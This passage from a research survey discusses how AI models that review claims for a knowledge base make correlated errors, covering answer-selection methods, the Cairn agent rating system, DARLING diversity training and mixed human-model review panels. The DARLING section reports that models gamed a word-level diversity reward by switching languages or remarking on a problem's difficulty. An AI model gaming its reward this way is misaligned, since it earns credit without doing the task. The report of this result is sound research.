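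In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used about 3,200 questions with known answers to train and tune a program that chooses among the answers of three small models. The program bases its choice on how similar the answers are, how good the reasoning appears and how accurate each model has been in the past. It was right on 60.3% of test questions, compared with 52.2% for a majority vote and 55.6% for the best single model. On a group of questions about popular misconceptions, it chose a plausible falsehood 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the majority vote. The programs that Chen tested for choosing between models gained almost nothing, perhaps because they used only the question, while Kallem's also used the answers.

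The exact figures in Kallem's study are hard to trust. Kallem reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and one example contrasts two cautious models with "most models", although there were three in all. The method also triples the computation for each question and needs retraining whenever a model changes. Kallem warns that it may amplify a bias that all the models share. Like any rule that selects among given answers, it cannot produce a right answer that every model missed.

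Someone with access to models' internal activity can use it to look for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used labelled claims to train a detector that ranks the claims two models both accept by how likely they are to be false. On familiar kinds of claim, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to 64–66%. The detector worked as well with internal activity from one model as from both, so comparing the two added little.

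Showing the reasoning behind each model's vote helps readers more than it improves accuracy. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that merges several models' reasoning into one diagram and marks how many models support each step. Its accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as that of voting and debate (69.0% to 70.3%). But people read the diagrams faster than debate transcripts or vote tallies, and 14 of 18 said they would prefer to use them. A reviewer could use such a diagram to decide which step to look up.

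### Ratings based on use

A rating can be more than an opinion if the rater has tried the thing it rates. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn on this principle and describe it in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. Agents use Cairn to rate tools, data sources and other agents after working with them. Each rating is a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with a weight for the strength of the evidence. Direct use gets a weight of 1 and inspection without use gets 0.5. Raters can choose to add reasons, measurements and a description of what went wrong.

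Cairn uses a version of the Beta score described earlier, with two changes. Old ratings lose half their weight every three days. The system also pulls scores towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

final score = c × average rating + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

Here n is the total weight of the ratings after this fading, and the average includes the two starting counts of 1. A single rating of 0 for a new tool lowers its final score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so one hostile or careless rater can do little damage.

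In simulations where most raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. The system failed abruptly when the number of agents giving false bad ratings approached the number of honest ones. It also failed when agents dealt only with well-rated partners, because badly rated agents then received no new ratings and their old ones faded. Detection of persistent liars scored 0.07 in that case, where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.00 when partners were chosen randomly.

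Honest raters in these simulations always know whether an interaction succeeded, which is a fair assumption for a tool that either returns the right file or does not. But an agent can use the wrong opening date for years without anything going wrong. If the ninety rated sources by whether they gave the right date, they would honestly mark the archive down, and Cairn's majority would be mistaken rather than dishonest. The three-day half-life also suits online services better than history. After a month, a rating based on a careful search of the archive would keep about a thousandth of its original weight.

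Chard and colleagues also tried their rating scale on Moltbook. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated three comments from each of 5,000 very active agents. The ratings had almost no relation to the agents' karma, with a correlation of 0.02. Typical karma was 116 for the high-rated agents and 117 for the low-rated ones. This supports the view that karma measures popularity rather than quality, but the ratings came from one model and did not test accuracy. A second judge, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.85, though the two models may agree because they share the same preferences.

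Warnings were harder to find than recommendations in Cairn's records. Chard and colleagues searched the records using descriptions of tasks that agents had carried out. The tool or source the agent had used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time for tools and sources with mostly bad ratings, compared with 72% for the rest. An agent that finds no complaints about a source therefore cannot conclude that the source is safe.

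### Training models to differ

Training more models on the same text will not supply a fact that the text lacks. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for models that sort cases into two classes. In their setting, several models learn from one sample of data, and harm is measured as the chance that all of them fail on the same case.

In the earlier example of a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people misses the group 37% of the time, and training more models on that sample does not help. Increasing the sample to about 4,600 people lowers the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 6,900 people lowers it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this kind of need for more data in the worst case.

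Retraining helps when an error comes from chance events in training rather than from the data. If 10% of training runs produce a model that misjudges a case for that reason alone, five separately trained models will all misjudge it only once in 100,000 times.

When the amount of data is fixed, Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing it. Two models trained on separate halves are each weaker, but they are often less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all the data. Dividing the data doesn't help with the rare group, however. The chance that both models miss it is still 37%, and each model alone now misses it 61% of the time. Hodel and West likewise found in training experiments that dividing text among many models hurts at first and helps only over repeated rounds.

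Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DARLING that does this. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a second program groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes use the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have a diversity of 1.

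Multiplying the two numbers means that an original but worthless answer earns nothing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training | Average number of different answers | Win rate on a test of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Compared with training for quality alone, DARLING raised single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by 7.6 to 10.2 points. However, rewarding unusual word sequences instead of different meanings lowered single-attempt accuracy below that of quality-only training. The models often earned this reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

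DARLING makes a single model's answers differ from each other, but two companies could both use it and end up with models that give the same set of varied answers. The method also relies on a separate measure of quality, which for mathematics was an answer key. Where a model supplies that measure, the method will reward answers that match the model's errors.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot answers they preferred, and put the same requests to 21 models. The range of values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included an answer that expressed traditional values, such as religious comfort for someone facing a loss.

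Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" worked much better than collecting more models, and 60% of the resulting sets included a traditional answer. Models trained on such sets learned people's differing preferences much better than those trained on answers sampled from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by people in the five countries.

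The study concerns values, on which people can reasonably differ, rather than facts. For a knowledge base, it suggests asking each agent for several different accounts of the same subject. This could bring out material that the models know but usually omit, such as critical opinions of a book, but it would not supply information missing from their corpora, such as a flood that no source mentions.

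### Places for people and local sources

A knowledge base can reserve seats on its review panels for contributors who use other sources, such as an archive or the local press. In the earlier example, only the ten archive users knew about the flood, and a random panel of five accepted their true claim 0.7% of the time. With one seat reserved for an archive user, the panel would still accept it only 4% of the time. Two reserved seats would raise the figure to 23%, and three would guarantee acceptance.

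An outsider can do more if any disagreement between the reserved seat and the rest of the panel sends the claim to the archive for checking. In the hundred-agent example, one reserved seat is then enough to catch every error, and this requires 100 checks for every 1,000 questions. The outsider should vote before seeing the other votes, for the reasons that favour hidden votes in general.

This arrangement depends on knowing which reviewers have a different source. The software cannot see what a reviewer consulted, and a reviewer who asks a chatbot adds little. Administrators could require a photograph of the document or a page reference, but that would slow reviewing and discourage volunteers. The simulation by O'Brien and colleagues offers some support for accepting these drawbacks. When AI advice was used frequently, its community did best if half of the researchers worked without the personalised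 adviser.

### When a more varied reviewer does worse

A second reviewer whose errors differ from the first's may also make more of them. The formula for false agreement shows when the lower correlation outweighs the extra errors. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 10% of false claims, and a claim enters the knowledge base only if both reviewers accept it. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewers' error rates, and the correlation between their errors, are the same for true claims as for false ones.

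| Second reviewer's error rate | Error correlation with the first | False claims published | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 3.2% | 26.8% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 4.4% | 35.6% |

Gorbett and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those values, replacing a reviewer from the same family with one from another family stops helping once the new reviewer's error rate reaches about 15%. This is one reason mixing families achieved so little in their tests. Even when variety reduces the number of false claims, it blocks more true ones.

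Choosing the most accurate model from each company does not avoid shared errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of seven families, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of the drop comes from having two fewer judges, but the remaining judges' errors were also more alike, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Kohli estimates that halving the average error correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would close about half the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Whether different architectures, specialist training or panels that include people could achieve this reduction is still unknown.

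Before paying for more models, the operators of a knowledge base can grade all the candidates on the same sample of questions and use the ceiling Chen describes to see how much the extra models could add.

If the errors of a source outside the corpus are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the source can be much less accurate than the similar model in the table's first row, wrong up to 42% of the time, and still let through no more false claims. At that error rate, however, the two reviewers together would block about 48% of true claims. Those rejections do little harm if each one leads to a check, but a knowledge base that deleted rejected claims would lose nearly half of its true ones.
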